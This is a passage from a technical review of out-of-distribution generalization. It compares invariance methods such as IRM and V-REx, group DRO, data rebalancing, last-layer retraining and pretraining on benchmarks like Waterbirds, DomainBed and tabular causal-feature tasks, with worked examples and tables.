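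One objection is that the method searches for examples with a negative correlation, so finding some is unsurprising. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer part of this objection. They measure the final correlation on new models, so the result can't come from quirks of the models used in the search. The result is weaker but still holds when the two groups of models have different architectures. Random subsets keep the positive correlation. The examples that models misclassify most often have a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain a negative one. The method also selects subsets of different sizes separately, yet they overlap more than they would by chance.

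However, these checks hold out models, not examples, so they show that other models would have the same trouble with the same images, but not that new images would contain a similar group. To show that, someone would need to describe the subset in a way that identifies new members, such as "infrared photographs", and test the description on fresh data. The descriptions found so far are weak. In the chest X-ray subset, the label "Pleural Other" applies to 68% of scans, compared with 61% in the full test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues had language and vision models describe the subsets of photographs and got phrases such as "extreme weather conditions", but they report that the results were inconsistent. They point out that networks can use features that people cannot see or name, which would make a good description impossible in some cases.

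It is also easy to misjudge the size of a subset from a correlation, because a correlation does not measure how large the differences between models are. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. Every model classifies 600 of them correctly. On another 300, the weaker of two models gets 150 right and the stronger 240. On the last 100, which have misleading backgrounds, the weaker model gets 40 right and the stronger only 20.

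| Images | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| the 600 easy and 100 misleading images | 91.4% | 88.6% |

The trend reverses on 70% of the test set, but only 10% of the images cause the reversal. The easy images enlarge the subset without changing which model is ahead. The share of patients whom a spurious correlation harms could therefore be far smaller than the 77% figure for chest X-rays.

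Mislabelled test images could produce the same pattern without any spurious feature, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. The check on the most misclassified examples doesn't fully exclude this, since nearly all models fail on those examples and there is little variation left to correlate. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models not trained on the task. These models' accuracy on the selected images rose with their in-distribution accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This counts somewhat against label errors as the explanation, since wrong labels should cause a reversal in those models too. The reversal seems to depend on training with the particular dataset, as it would if models picked up spurious features from it.

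Selecting by the criterion therefore weakens the claim about how common such failures are, but not the claim that they exist. Better models can do worse on a group of images even when the correlation over the whole test set is positive. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings accordingly describes accuracy on the line as something that "can be" an artifact of mixing different examples, where another version has "is often".

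### Different shifts and conflicting rankings

Benchmarks also differ in the kind of shift they contain. *OoD-Bench* (2021), Ye and colleagues' comparison, measures the amount of correlation shift (a changed spurious correlation) and diversity shift (unfamiliar inputs) in each dataset. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), for example, still uses this distinction.

Ye and colleagues found that most datasets contain almost entirely diversity shift or almost entirely correlation shift, and that most algorithms do not do equally well on both. The DomainBed results fit the second finding. When models were selected using test data, IRM and V-REx beat ERM on Colored MNIST, which has a correlation shift, but on average did worse than ERM on the other datasets. Several of those have test images in a new artistic style, and the training environments give an invariance penalty little information about such a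 change. For example, if they all contain colour pictures, comparing them cannot show which features will remain in a black-and-white sketch.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to rely on averages over datasets and to prioritize benchmarks without accuracy on the line.

Restricting the comparison to datasets with spurious correlations doesn't produce a consistent ranking either. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell and colleagues (2024) used published worst-group accuracies for many methods to calculate how well results on one dataset predicted those on another. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do badly on NICO++, which shows objects in varied settings.

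A dataset that had become too easy could cause such disagreement, because all methods would score about the same and chance would decide their order. Bell and colleagues rule this out for Waterbirds and NICO++. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the standard deviations between methods were similar, at 6.2 and 5.8 points. The benchmarks do separate the methods, but the rankings differ, so doing best on one benchmark is weak evidence that a method removes spurious correlations in general.

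*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests why the datasets might differ. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between groups, which suits methods that compare environments or groups. The shifts in DomainBed's photographs are subtler and involve many features at once, so the paper's guarantees of success may not apply. Another possible explanation for the ties on DomainBed is therefore that the photographs contain harmful spurious correlations that current methods cannot find.

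### How often harmful reversals occur

The main counterargument is that, although most benchmarks fail the criterion, deployed systems may rarely encounter harmful reversals. If even the realistic shifts in WILDS rarely contain one, there may be little practical need for invariance methods. Teney and colleagues cite a similar explanation by Mania and Sra, who attribute accuracy on the line to the mildness of the shifts in many benchmarks. On this view, ERM outperforms invariance methods because it is better suited to the conditions that models usually face.

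The first example above gives a rough idea of how common reversals would have to be for the invariant model to have the higher average accuracy. It loses 8 points when the background agrees 70% of the time and gains 16 when it agrees 10% of the time. If those are the only two possibilities, more than a third of new environments would have to be of the second kind. Someone who wants the best worst-case accuracy would choose the invariant model if there were any chance of a reversal.

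However, benchmarks are a poor guide to that frequency because researchers did not draw them at random from real deployments. A few test hospitals give little evidence of how often a new hospital will differ in a harmful way. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues propose building tests around natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that break familiar correlations.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also argue that a correlation can be harmful even if it holds on average. For example, a link between gender and occupation may hold in both the training and the test data because the same social bias shaped both. A recommendation system that uses the link scores well on new data but gives poor recommendations to people who do not fit the pattern.

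A medical case described by Stanford HAI raises the same problem. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If most of the positive scans at a new hospital also show tubes, the network will have high average accuracy there. But the patients who most need the network have not been diagnosed yet, so they have no tube.

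## The view that invariant features are the wrong target

Some researchers doubt that even a perfect invariant predictor would be worth having, which the explanations so far assume. A feature whose link to the label varies can still carry information that the stable features lack, so leaving it out can reduce accuracy. The relationships that are supposed to be stable may also differ from place to place. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, where people can pick out the likely causes of the label by hand. Researchers can therefore test whether invariant features are the right target separately from whether IRM can find them.

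### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models that use only likely causes of the label with models that use every variable. They collected 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, most of them from TableShift, and sorted the variables with help from published research and, for some hospital data, a doctor. They called a variable causal if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences it. The larger "arguably causal" set adds variables that plausibly influence the label, even if the label may also influence them. The table shows how they sorted the variables in two tasks.

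| Group | Does this person earn more than $56,000? | Does this person have diabetes? |
|---|---|---|
| causal | 4: age, sex, race, place of birth | 4: education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| added in the arguably causal set | 11, such as occupation and hours worked | 13, such as weight, diet and exercise |
| effects of the label | 3, such as buying private health insurance | 6, such as high blood pressure |
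| other | 5, such as marital status and survey year | 2: state and survey year |

For each set of variables, they tuned between 12 and 23 kinds of model on the training environments and tested them on a new one, such as New England in the income task. In all 16 tasks, models with all the variables had the best accuracy both in and out of distribution, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal set also beat the causal set in all 16. In seven tasks, models with only the causal set did little more than predict the more common answer.

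The causal variables also did not make up for their lower accuracy with a smaller drop in accuracy in a new environment. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the variables. The causal set had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where the causal models predicted the majority class.

Five tasks included effects of the label, which are the riskiest predictors according to causal theory. Adding these variables to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks. On their own, the effects of the label predicted no better in distribution than always giving the more common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

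Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, V-REx and three related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training environments. None of the five beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction could be run on six tasks, and it identified causes in only one of them.

Sorting the variables involves judgment, so the researchers checked whether a sorting mistake could have produced the result. They removed each variable in turn from the causal set, added each excluded variable in turn to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. These checks took about 460,000 additional models. The only exception was in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools, where the mix of skills was different. But the skill is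 one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception does not favour causal selection.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason for the overall result. If environments differ only in how common each type of person is, the same classifier is best in all of them, and a model close to the best in one is close to the best in the others. They state this for any positive reweighting of the examples, but it can fail if the weights depend on the label as well as the inputs. They add that the result would not surprise social scientists, because causal effects often vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

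### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study's results reflect a failed assumption more than a flaw in the principle. They examined the three datasets where the causal models were furthest behind the models with all the variables. Many of the variables sorted as causal or arguably causal were among those whose relationship to the label changed most between environments. These included race and place of birth in the income data, and age and difficulties with vision or thinking in the public health insurance data. Many non-causal variables had a relationship to the label that hardly changed, so the models with all the variables had more stable information to use.

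Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the sorting was wrong or unobserved variables interfered. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because causal theory predicts a stable relationship only between the label and all of its causes together. The link between income and place of birth can therefore change even if birthplace is a cause of income.

They also simulated a case where dropping variables does help. The label is

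y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s sets the strength and direction of their link to the label. In training, s is 1. Suppose the features are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1, and the r term has variance B in training. The average squared errors in a new environment are then

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²·B

x only: 1 + s²·B.

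If s stays at 1, using all the features is better, with an error of 1 instead of 1 + B. If s changes to −1, using x alone is better, with an error of 1 + B instead of 1 + 4B. Machlanski and colleagues found the same ranking in each case. The two errors in the formulas are equal at s = ½, so dropping r reduces the error only if the link loses more than half its strength.

However, r appears in the equation that produces y, so by the usual definition r is also a cause, though its effect varies. The simulation therefore supports using stable features, whether or not they are causes. But model builders can't know whether a feature is stable in a new environment until they have labels from it.

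### Hidden common causes

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues propose in *When Shift Happens* (2025, later presented at ICLR 2026) that the assumption can fail when the distribution of a hidden confounder differs between environments. A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that influences both the inputs and the label. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When the confounder's distribution shifts, the inputs, the label frequencies and the relationship between inputs and label can all change at once.

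One of their simulations uses a hidden confounder U:

X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise

The average of U is −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. Suppose U has variance 1 within each environment and both noise terms have variance 1. Within each environment, the best line for predicting Y from X has a slope of +0.45. In the pooled data the slope is −1.07, because the environment with higher values of X has much lower values of Y. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

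Invariance penalties cannot correct the pooled rule, −1.07X, in this example. The rule has the same error in both training environments, so its V-REx penalty is zero. Its IRMv1 penalty is also zero, because rescaling its output would not lower the error in either environment. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, V-REx and group DRO all learned the wrong trend.

The next table gives the average squared error in a new environment where U averages 4. The proxy equals U plus noise of variance 0.25.

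| Inputs | Rule | Error |
|---|---|---|
| X, pooled regression | −1.07X | 38 |
| X, its true causal effect | X | 69 |
| X and its average in the environment | 0.45X − 6.12 × average | 4.7 |
| X and the proxy | 0.86X − 1.86 × proxy | 2.0 |
| X and U itself | X − 2U | 1.0 |

The true causal effect of X gives the worst predictions because U has shifted and the rule leaves it out. The average of X helps because it indicates the average of U in that environment. The proxy helps even more, although it is neither a cause nor an effect of Y and a search for causes would discard it.

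This may be why non-causal variables were useful in the 16 tasks. Nastl and Hardt removed such variables from the income data one at a time, and accuracy dropped when they removed either marital status or insurance through an employer. They suggest that these variables reflect a person's social and economic situation, much of which the survey does not record.

The argument is consistent with the earlier proof by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM when there are hidden confounders. In their model, some features keep a fixed relationship with the label, so an invariant predictor exists, whereas X has no such relationship with Y in the example above.

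Reddy and colleagues also present a general theorem, according to which a model facing hidden confounding should learn as much as possible about the label within each environment instead of enforcing one relationship for all. The proof is less convincing than the example. Let I(A;B) be the information that A and B share, and I(A;B|C) the information they share once C is known. For features X that cause the label Y, and with E for the environment, the proof uses two inequalities:

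I(X;E|Y) ≥ I(X;E) and I(Y;E|X) ≤ I(Y;E).

But I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E) always equals I(Y;E|X) − I(Y;E). One inequality requires this difference to be at least zero and the other at most zero, so the theorem covers only the case where it is zero.

The evidence that hidden confounding is common in real data is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift in eight tabular datasets and treated them as signs of hidden confounding, but other changes could cause the same shifts. Their estimates of I(Y;E|X) are close to 2 on seven of the datasets, which is impossible because a yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit. They got their list of possible confounders by asking GPT-4o. Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation for the shifts in these datasets, but they have not shown that it is the main one.

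### Boosting, networks and invariance methods

Reddy and colleagues compared five methods on the tabular data, using the same three sets of variables as Nastl and Hardt. Boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and five random settings for each method.

| Method | In distribution, all variables | New environment, causal | New environment, arguably causal | New environment, all variables |
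|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Plain network | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

In the new environment, every method did worst with the causal set. Expanding from the causal set to the arguably causal set mattered much more than expanding from there to all the variables, which slightly lowered the accuracy of the plain network, group DRO and V-REx. Much of the benefit of using more variables therefore comes from variables that may be causes.

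Boosting beat the plain network by only 0.2 points with the causal variables but by 3.7 points with all the variables. This fits the idea that boosting makes better use of proxies, but there are other explanations. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, mentions that boosting also reduces variance, copes with missing variables and selects features.

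IRM's low scores probably reflect failed training. In a second comparison, Reddy and colleagues tuned the plain network, group DRO and IRM on five datasets and ran each five times. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy in percent for three of the datasets, with the standard deviation across runs for IRM.

| Task | Plain network | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.5 | 80.2 | 60.2 ± 0.0 |
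| Food stamps | 82.0 | 81.4 | 78.0 ± 0.0 |
| Diabetes | 83.2 | 82.9 | 43.5 ± 31.9 |

A network that predicts the same label for everyone would get exactly the same score in every run, as IRM did on income and food stamps. The diabetes result matches what would happen if two of the five runs predicted "no diabetes" for everyone and the other three predicted "diabetes". IRM seems to have collapsed, as it did on Colored MNIST when the penalty was too large. These scores are evidence about how hard IRM is to train, but weak evidence about the value of invariant features.

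The income data also show why ignoring variables does not guarantee a small drop in accuracy. IRM's accuracy fell from 67.9% in distribution to 60.2% in New England, while the plain network's fell only from 82.9% to 81.5%. If IRM predicted the same class for everyone, its drop came entirely from the different share of high earners there.

### Using unstable features where they work

If unlabeled data from a new environment are available, a model can adjust how it uses an unstable feature there, so it does not have to choose permanently between using the feature and discarding it.

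Eastwood and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023. It treats the predictions of the stable features as provisional labels for the new data, and uses them to relearn what the unstable features indicate. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere, while the background matches the animal only 10% of the time in a new environment. If the two kinds of error are independent, the background matches the provisional labels in

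0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%

of the photographs. Since the model knows that shape is right 80% of the time, it can work backwards from 26% to the true figure of 10%. It then knows to treat a green background as evidence for a camel, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for shape alone.

The method requires a stable feature to start from, and the stable and unstable features must be independent given the label. Reddy and colleagues point out that ERM remained competitive with it on a real medical dataset that was not built for this problem.

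Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, adapt only the choice of variables. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Fit a separate predictor for each candidate set of variables, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarize the inputs in each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that uses these summaries to choose the set with the lowest error.
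4. In a new environment, calculate the summaries from unlabeled inputs and use the set that the rule selects.

Their running example has an observed cause C, a hidden cause H and a proxy P:

Y = H + C + noise

P = H − C + noise

All the variances are 1. On unchanged data, the best predictor from C alone is C, and the best predictor from both is 1.5C + 0.5P. The table gives the average squared error of each predictor after different changes to the data.

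| Change in the new environment | C only | C and P |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| extra noise of variance 16 in P | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| average of H rises by 4 | 18.0 | 5.5 |
| average of P rises by 4 because of a measurement fault | 2.0 | 5.5 |

Extra noise raises the variance of P from 3 to 19, so the method can detect it without labels and drop the proxy. The method cannot distinguish the last two rows this way, because in both the average of P rises by 4 and nothing else about the observed inputs changes. Yet the proxy is very useful in one row and harmful in the other. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of the unlabeled inputs is enough in such cases.

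Their method had lower errors than fixed sets of variables in simulations and two applications, though they describe the gains on census income data as small. The proxy must also fail in some of the training environments, or the method cannot learn when to drop it.

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with a mixture of experts, each specializing in one value of the hidden confounder. Reddy and colleagues note that this assumes the confounder takes no new values in the new environment. Others are trying to keep invariance and adapt it to hidden confounding, as Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2026) do in *Boosted Control Functions*.

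### Average accuracy and worst-case guarantees

The theoretical case for causal features is about performance in the worst environment. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that using only the invariant features is optimal in an adversarial setting, where the new environment may change everything else in the most harmful way. Arjovsky and colleagues used essentially the same worst-case standard to argue for IRM.

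Results on 16 tasks cannot refute this theorem, since each task contains only one shift, which may be far from the worst possible. Nastl and Hardt say they do not dispute the theorem, but they question whether its assumptions are realistic. In their simulations, causal features were best only when the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the label.

The choice depends on how often a link reverses, as in the earlier example with obscured animals. In the simulation by Machlanski and colleagues, the model that uses only x has the lower average error if s changes to −1 in more than a quarter of new environments and stays at 1 in the rest. It has the lower worst-case error if s changes to −1 in even one new environment.

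Using all the features is not always better on average, though. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give examples where the training environments are diverse enough for the invariant predictor to beat pooling on that measure. They also show how to use all the features once examples from the new environment are available.

Dropping the non-causal features also doesn't always protect against the worst case, because the guarantee requires all the causes of Y to be among the inputs. In the example from Zuo and Wang, if the average of the hidden cause rises by d, the error is 2 + d² with the observed cause alone and 1.5 + d²/4 with the proxy as well. Both errors grow without limit, but the error with the observed cause alone grows about four times as fast. Someone who wants worst-case protection therefore has to judge whether the hidden causes or their proxies are more likely to change.

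Nastl and Hardt describe a medical case where average accuracy would be a poor way to judge a model. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients had a low enough risk of death to be treated at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that uses this link will predict deaths well at any hospital with the same policy. But if doctors relied on the model to send patients with asthma home, those patients would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

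## The view that varied data and rebalancing work better

According to this view, invariance objectives may be unnecessary even if they work, because simpler tools already provide most of the robustness they aim for. If researchers know that backgrounds mislead a network, they can rebalance the training data until the background no longer predicts the label. If they don't know what will mislead it, they can start from a network pretrained on images so varied that few new environments differ much from its training data. Both tools have produced large gains on standard datasets, but each depends on information that IRM was designed not to need.

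### Training for the worst group

The best-known method that uses group labels is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Its groups are usually combinations of a label and a spurious attribute. The Waterbirds training set has four: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues train the network to minimize

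max over all groups g of R_g(f),

where R_g is the average loss in group g. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Draw a training example and multiply its group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to lower the loss on that example, with a step size proportional to the group's weight.
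4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that groups with a high loss gain influence.

The effect of rebalancing depends heavily on how the groups are defined. In DomainBed each group was a whole environment, and group DRO did not beat ERM. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour predicts the label in both training environments, so it remains predictive however the two are weighted. If the groups are instead the four combinations of colour and label, an equal mixture has as many red as green images for each label. Colour then no longer predicts the label, but shape is as useful as before. However, defining these groups requires knowing that colour is the problem, and someone who knows that could convert the images to greyscale instead.

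Group DRO has the same weakness as the invariance penalties. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so changing how much each group counts has little effect. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and blond men are the rarest group. With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then penalized large network weights much more strongly, which kept the networks from fitting every training example. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8%.

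Small groups are still easier to overfit, so a refinement adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, the best value reported for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the largest group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Rebalancing

Two of IRM's inventors, Martin Arjovsky and David Lopez-Paz, helped to test whether something even simpler would do. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared four ways of balancing the data before ordinary training:

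- Class subsampling discards examples at random until every class is as small as the smallest one.
- Group subsampling does the same for groups.
- Class reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples so that each class appears equally often in training.
- Group reweighting does the same for groups.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
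|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Class subsampling | no | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| Class reweighting | no | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 87.6 | 84.3 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 | 86.9 |

Group subsampling matches group DRO within the error bars, although it keeps only 56 images from each Waterbirds group (224 of the original 4,795) and about 3% of the CelebA images. It also trains about seven times faster than group DRO.

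ERM's scores are far higher than in the earlier study, where its best worst-group accuracy was 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Tuning probably explains the difference. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for that data. When they selected on average accuracy, the methods' worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 10 to 24 points. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a network than for training it. Much of a robustness method's apparent advantage can therefore come from the validation data.

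Balancing did not always match group DRO. On MultiNLI, group DRO scored 78.0% and the best balancing method 69.6%. The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are spuriously linked to contradiction. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain such a word. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, since group subsampling discards more than 95% of the data.

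Rebalancing may also explain why IRM and CORAL beat ERM on the WILDS toxic-comment dataset, where the code for both methods drew extra examples from the smaller group. But group balancing requires someone to identify the spurious attribute and label it in the data, which must include at least a few examples of every combination of attribute and class. IRM requires only a record of which environment each example came from.

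Some methods try to rebalance without group labels. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, first train a network that concentrates on the easiest examples, in which the spurious feature tends to match the label. A second network then learns what the first missed. The method uses the two networks' losses to give each image separate difficulty scores for its spurious and stable features, then uses these scores to choose a small training set. With 10% of the Waterbirds images, this raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by about 11 points.

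The method assumes that networks learn the spurious feature first. In the simplified model that Fazla and Hashemi analyse, this happens when

(2α − 1) · (strength of the spurious feature) > strength of the stable feature,

where α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. For Waterbirds, α is 95%, so the background only has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If the stable feature were easier to learn, the method would confuse the two. This is the same kind of dependence that the ZIN proof showed to be unavoidable without further information.

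### Retraining only the last layer

A network may fail on waterbirds on land because it never learned to recognize waterbirds, or because its last layer gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue for the second explanation. Their method, deep feature reweighting, is simple:

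1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small held-out dataset in which every group is equally common, and fit a new last layer to the frozen features, with a penalty that lets it drop irrelevant ones.
4. Repeat step 3 ten times with different balanced samples and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, close to group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell by about 4 points on both datasets.

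In a further experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the same birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained only on birds against grey. The first network had learned to recognize birds almost as well as the second, but in ordinary images the background overrode the bird features.

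If ERM already learns good features, group DRO may only be improving the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by retraining the last layers of networks trained with each method. On Waterbirds, retraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's fell slightly, from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robustness method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining.

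However, Waterbirds exaggerates the case. Izmailov and colleagues also took a standard ImageNet network that had not been trained on the Waterbirds training set and fitted only a last layer to balanced data, which gave 88.2%. A larger network with broader pretraining reached 94.0% the same way, and training its features on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. The features for recognizing birds came mostly from pretraining, which also helps explain why 224 images were enough for group subsampling. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

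In other settings, the network's features are not always good enough for a new last layer to classify images accurately. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to tell them apart reliably. When the digit matched in 99% of the images, a new last layer did almost as well as a network trained without the digits.

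They also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with the original texture removed. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised the share to 81.4%.

Two other results also suggest that retraining the last layer is not always enough. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that last-layer retraining can help the worst group in medical images but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) compared it with a method that trains the features to stay the same when an image generator replaces the background. The two methods scored almost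 the same on Waterbirds, at 92.3% and 92.5%. On MetaShift, another dataset of objects in changing contexts, last-layer retraining scored 72.8% and the method that changed the features scored 81.7%. The latter had the advantage of extra generated images and group labels in training, but the nine-point gap suggests that the features were also part of the problem.

### Domain-adjusted regression

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, examined the same question for new environments. They trained networks with ERM on DomainBed datasets, froze the features and fitted a new last layer to data that included images from the test environment, but not the ones used to measure accuracy. They call this "cheating", because domain generalization methods may not use data from the test environment. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points above the best legitimate methods and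 usually close to that of a network trained on all the environments from the start. The same procedure did not ensure good accuracy with features from pretraining alone, so ordinary training on the other environments had made the features more useful.

A good last layer therefore exists for these features, but this does not show how to find it without data from the new environment. Domain-adjusted regression is an attempt to do so:

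1. Train a network with ERM and freeze its features.
2. In each training environment e, multiply the features by Σₑ^(−1/2), where Σₑ is their covariance matrix. This gives them the same spread in every direction.
3. Fit one linear classifier to the adjusted features from all environments. Add a penalty unless the average features of each environment give every class the same probability, so that a shift in the average cannot sway the answer.
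4. In a new environment, use the average of the training adjustments.

This method aligns the network's features after training, whereas feature matching changes the features themselves. It can also keep a feature that varies between environments, which IRM cannot. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that it has the lowest possible worst-case error in a model where the new environment may differ by any amount in the ways that the training environments differ from each other, but only slightly in other ways.

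They compared it with other linear classifiers on the same frozen features. Size-weighted ERM gives each example less weight the larger its environment is. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the test environments.

| Dataset | ERM | Size-weighted ERM | IRM | Domain-adjusted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
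| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

On DomainNet, IRM now beats ERM by about two points, whereas it was more than five points behind when DomainBed trained whole networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that IRM either learns worse features or is harder to optimize in a deep network. But size-weighted ERM does about as well as IRM on all four datasets. IRM's objective also weights every environment equally, so its gain over ERM here may come from rebalancing rather than the invariance penalty.

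### What pretraining adds

Pretraining has raised scores on these benchmarks far more than any training objective. ERM's accuracy on PACS is about 13 points higher with a large CLIP model than it was in DomainBed, where CORAL led ERM by less than one point. On one dataset in the 2026 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, an off-the-shelf CLIP model scored 20 points higher than the best specialized method.

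These comparisons change both the network's size and its pretraining. Yu separates the two on Office-Home by keeping the same 50-layer network and changing only how it was pretrained. After ordinary training on the benchmark, the network's accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 65.5%. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, reached 73.5%.

Yu also ran ten algorithms from different starting points. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over five datasets. SWAD averages the network's weights over the course of training and is not an invariance objective.

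| Starting point | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Fishr | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer network, pretrained with labels | 69.6 | 67.5 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| 50-layer network, pretrained without labels | 65.7 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 71.8 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 |

The last two rows use the same test procedure. Between them, ERM's score rises by 6.1 points and CORAL's lead over ERM shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.1. The first row comes mostly from older results that used a slightly different procedure.

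### Whether the new environments were new

A pretrained model's high score shows that it handles the test images, but not that it generalized to an unfamiliar environment. CLIP, for example, learns from hundreds of millions of web images, many of which may resemble the test environment.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, checked this for renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate renditions from natural images, and applied it to about 200 million web images of the kind used to train CLIP. At least 7.9% of the web images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet (about 5,000). Sketches are therefore a much newer environment for an ImageNet network than for CLIP.

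Earlier researchers had removed near-copies of the test images from the web data and found that CLIP still did well, which seemed to rule out contamination. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so CLIP could still learn the style. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on only natural images, 57 million of them, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalization to new environments.

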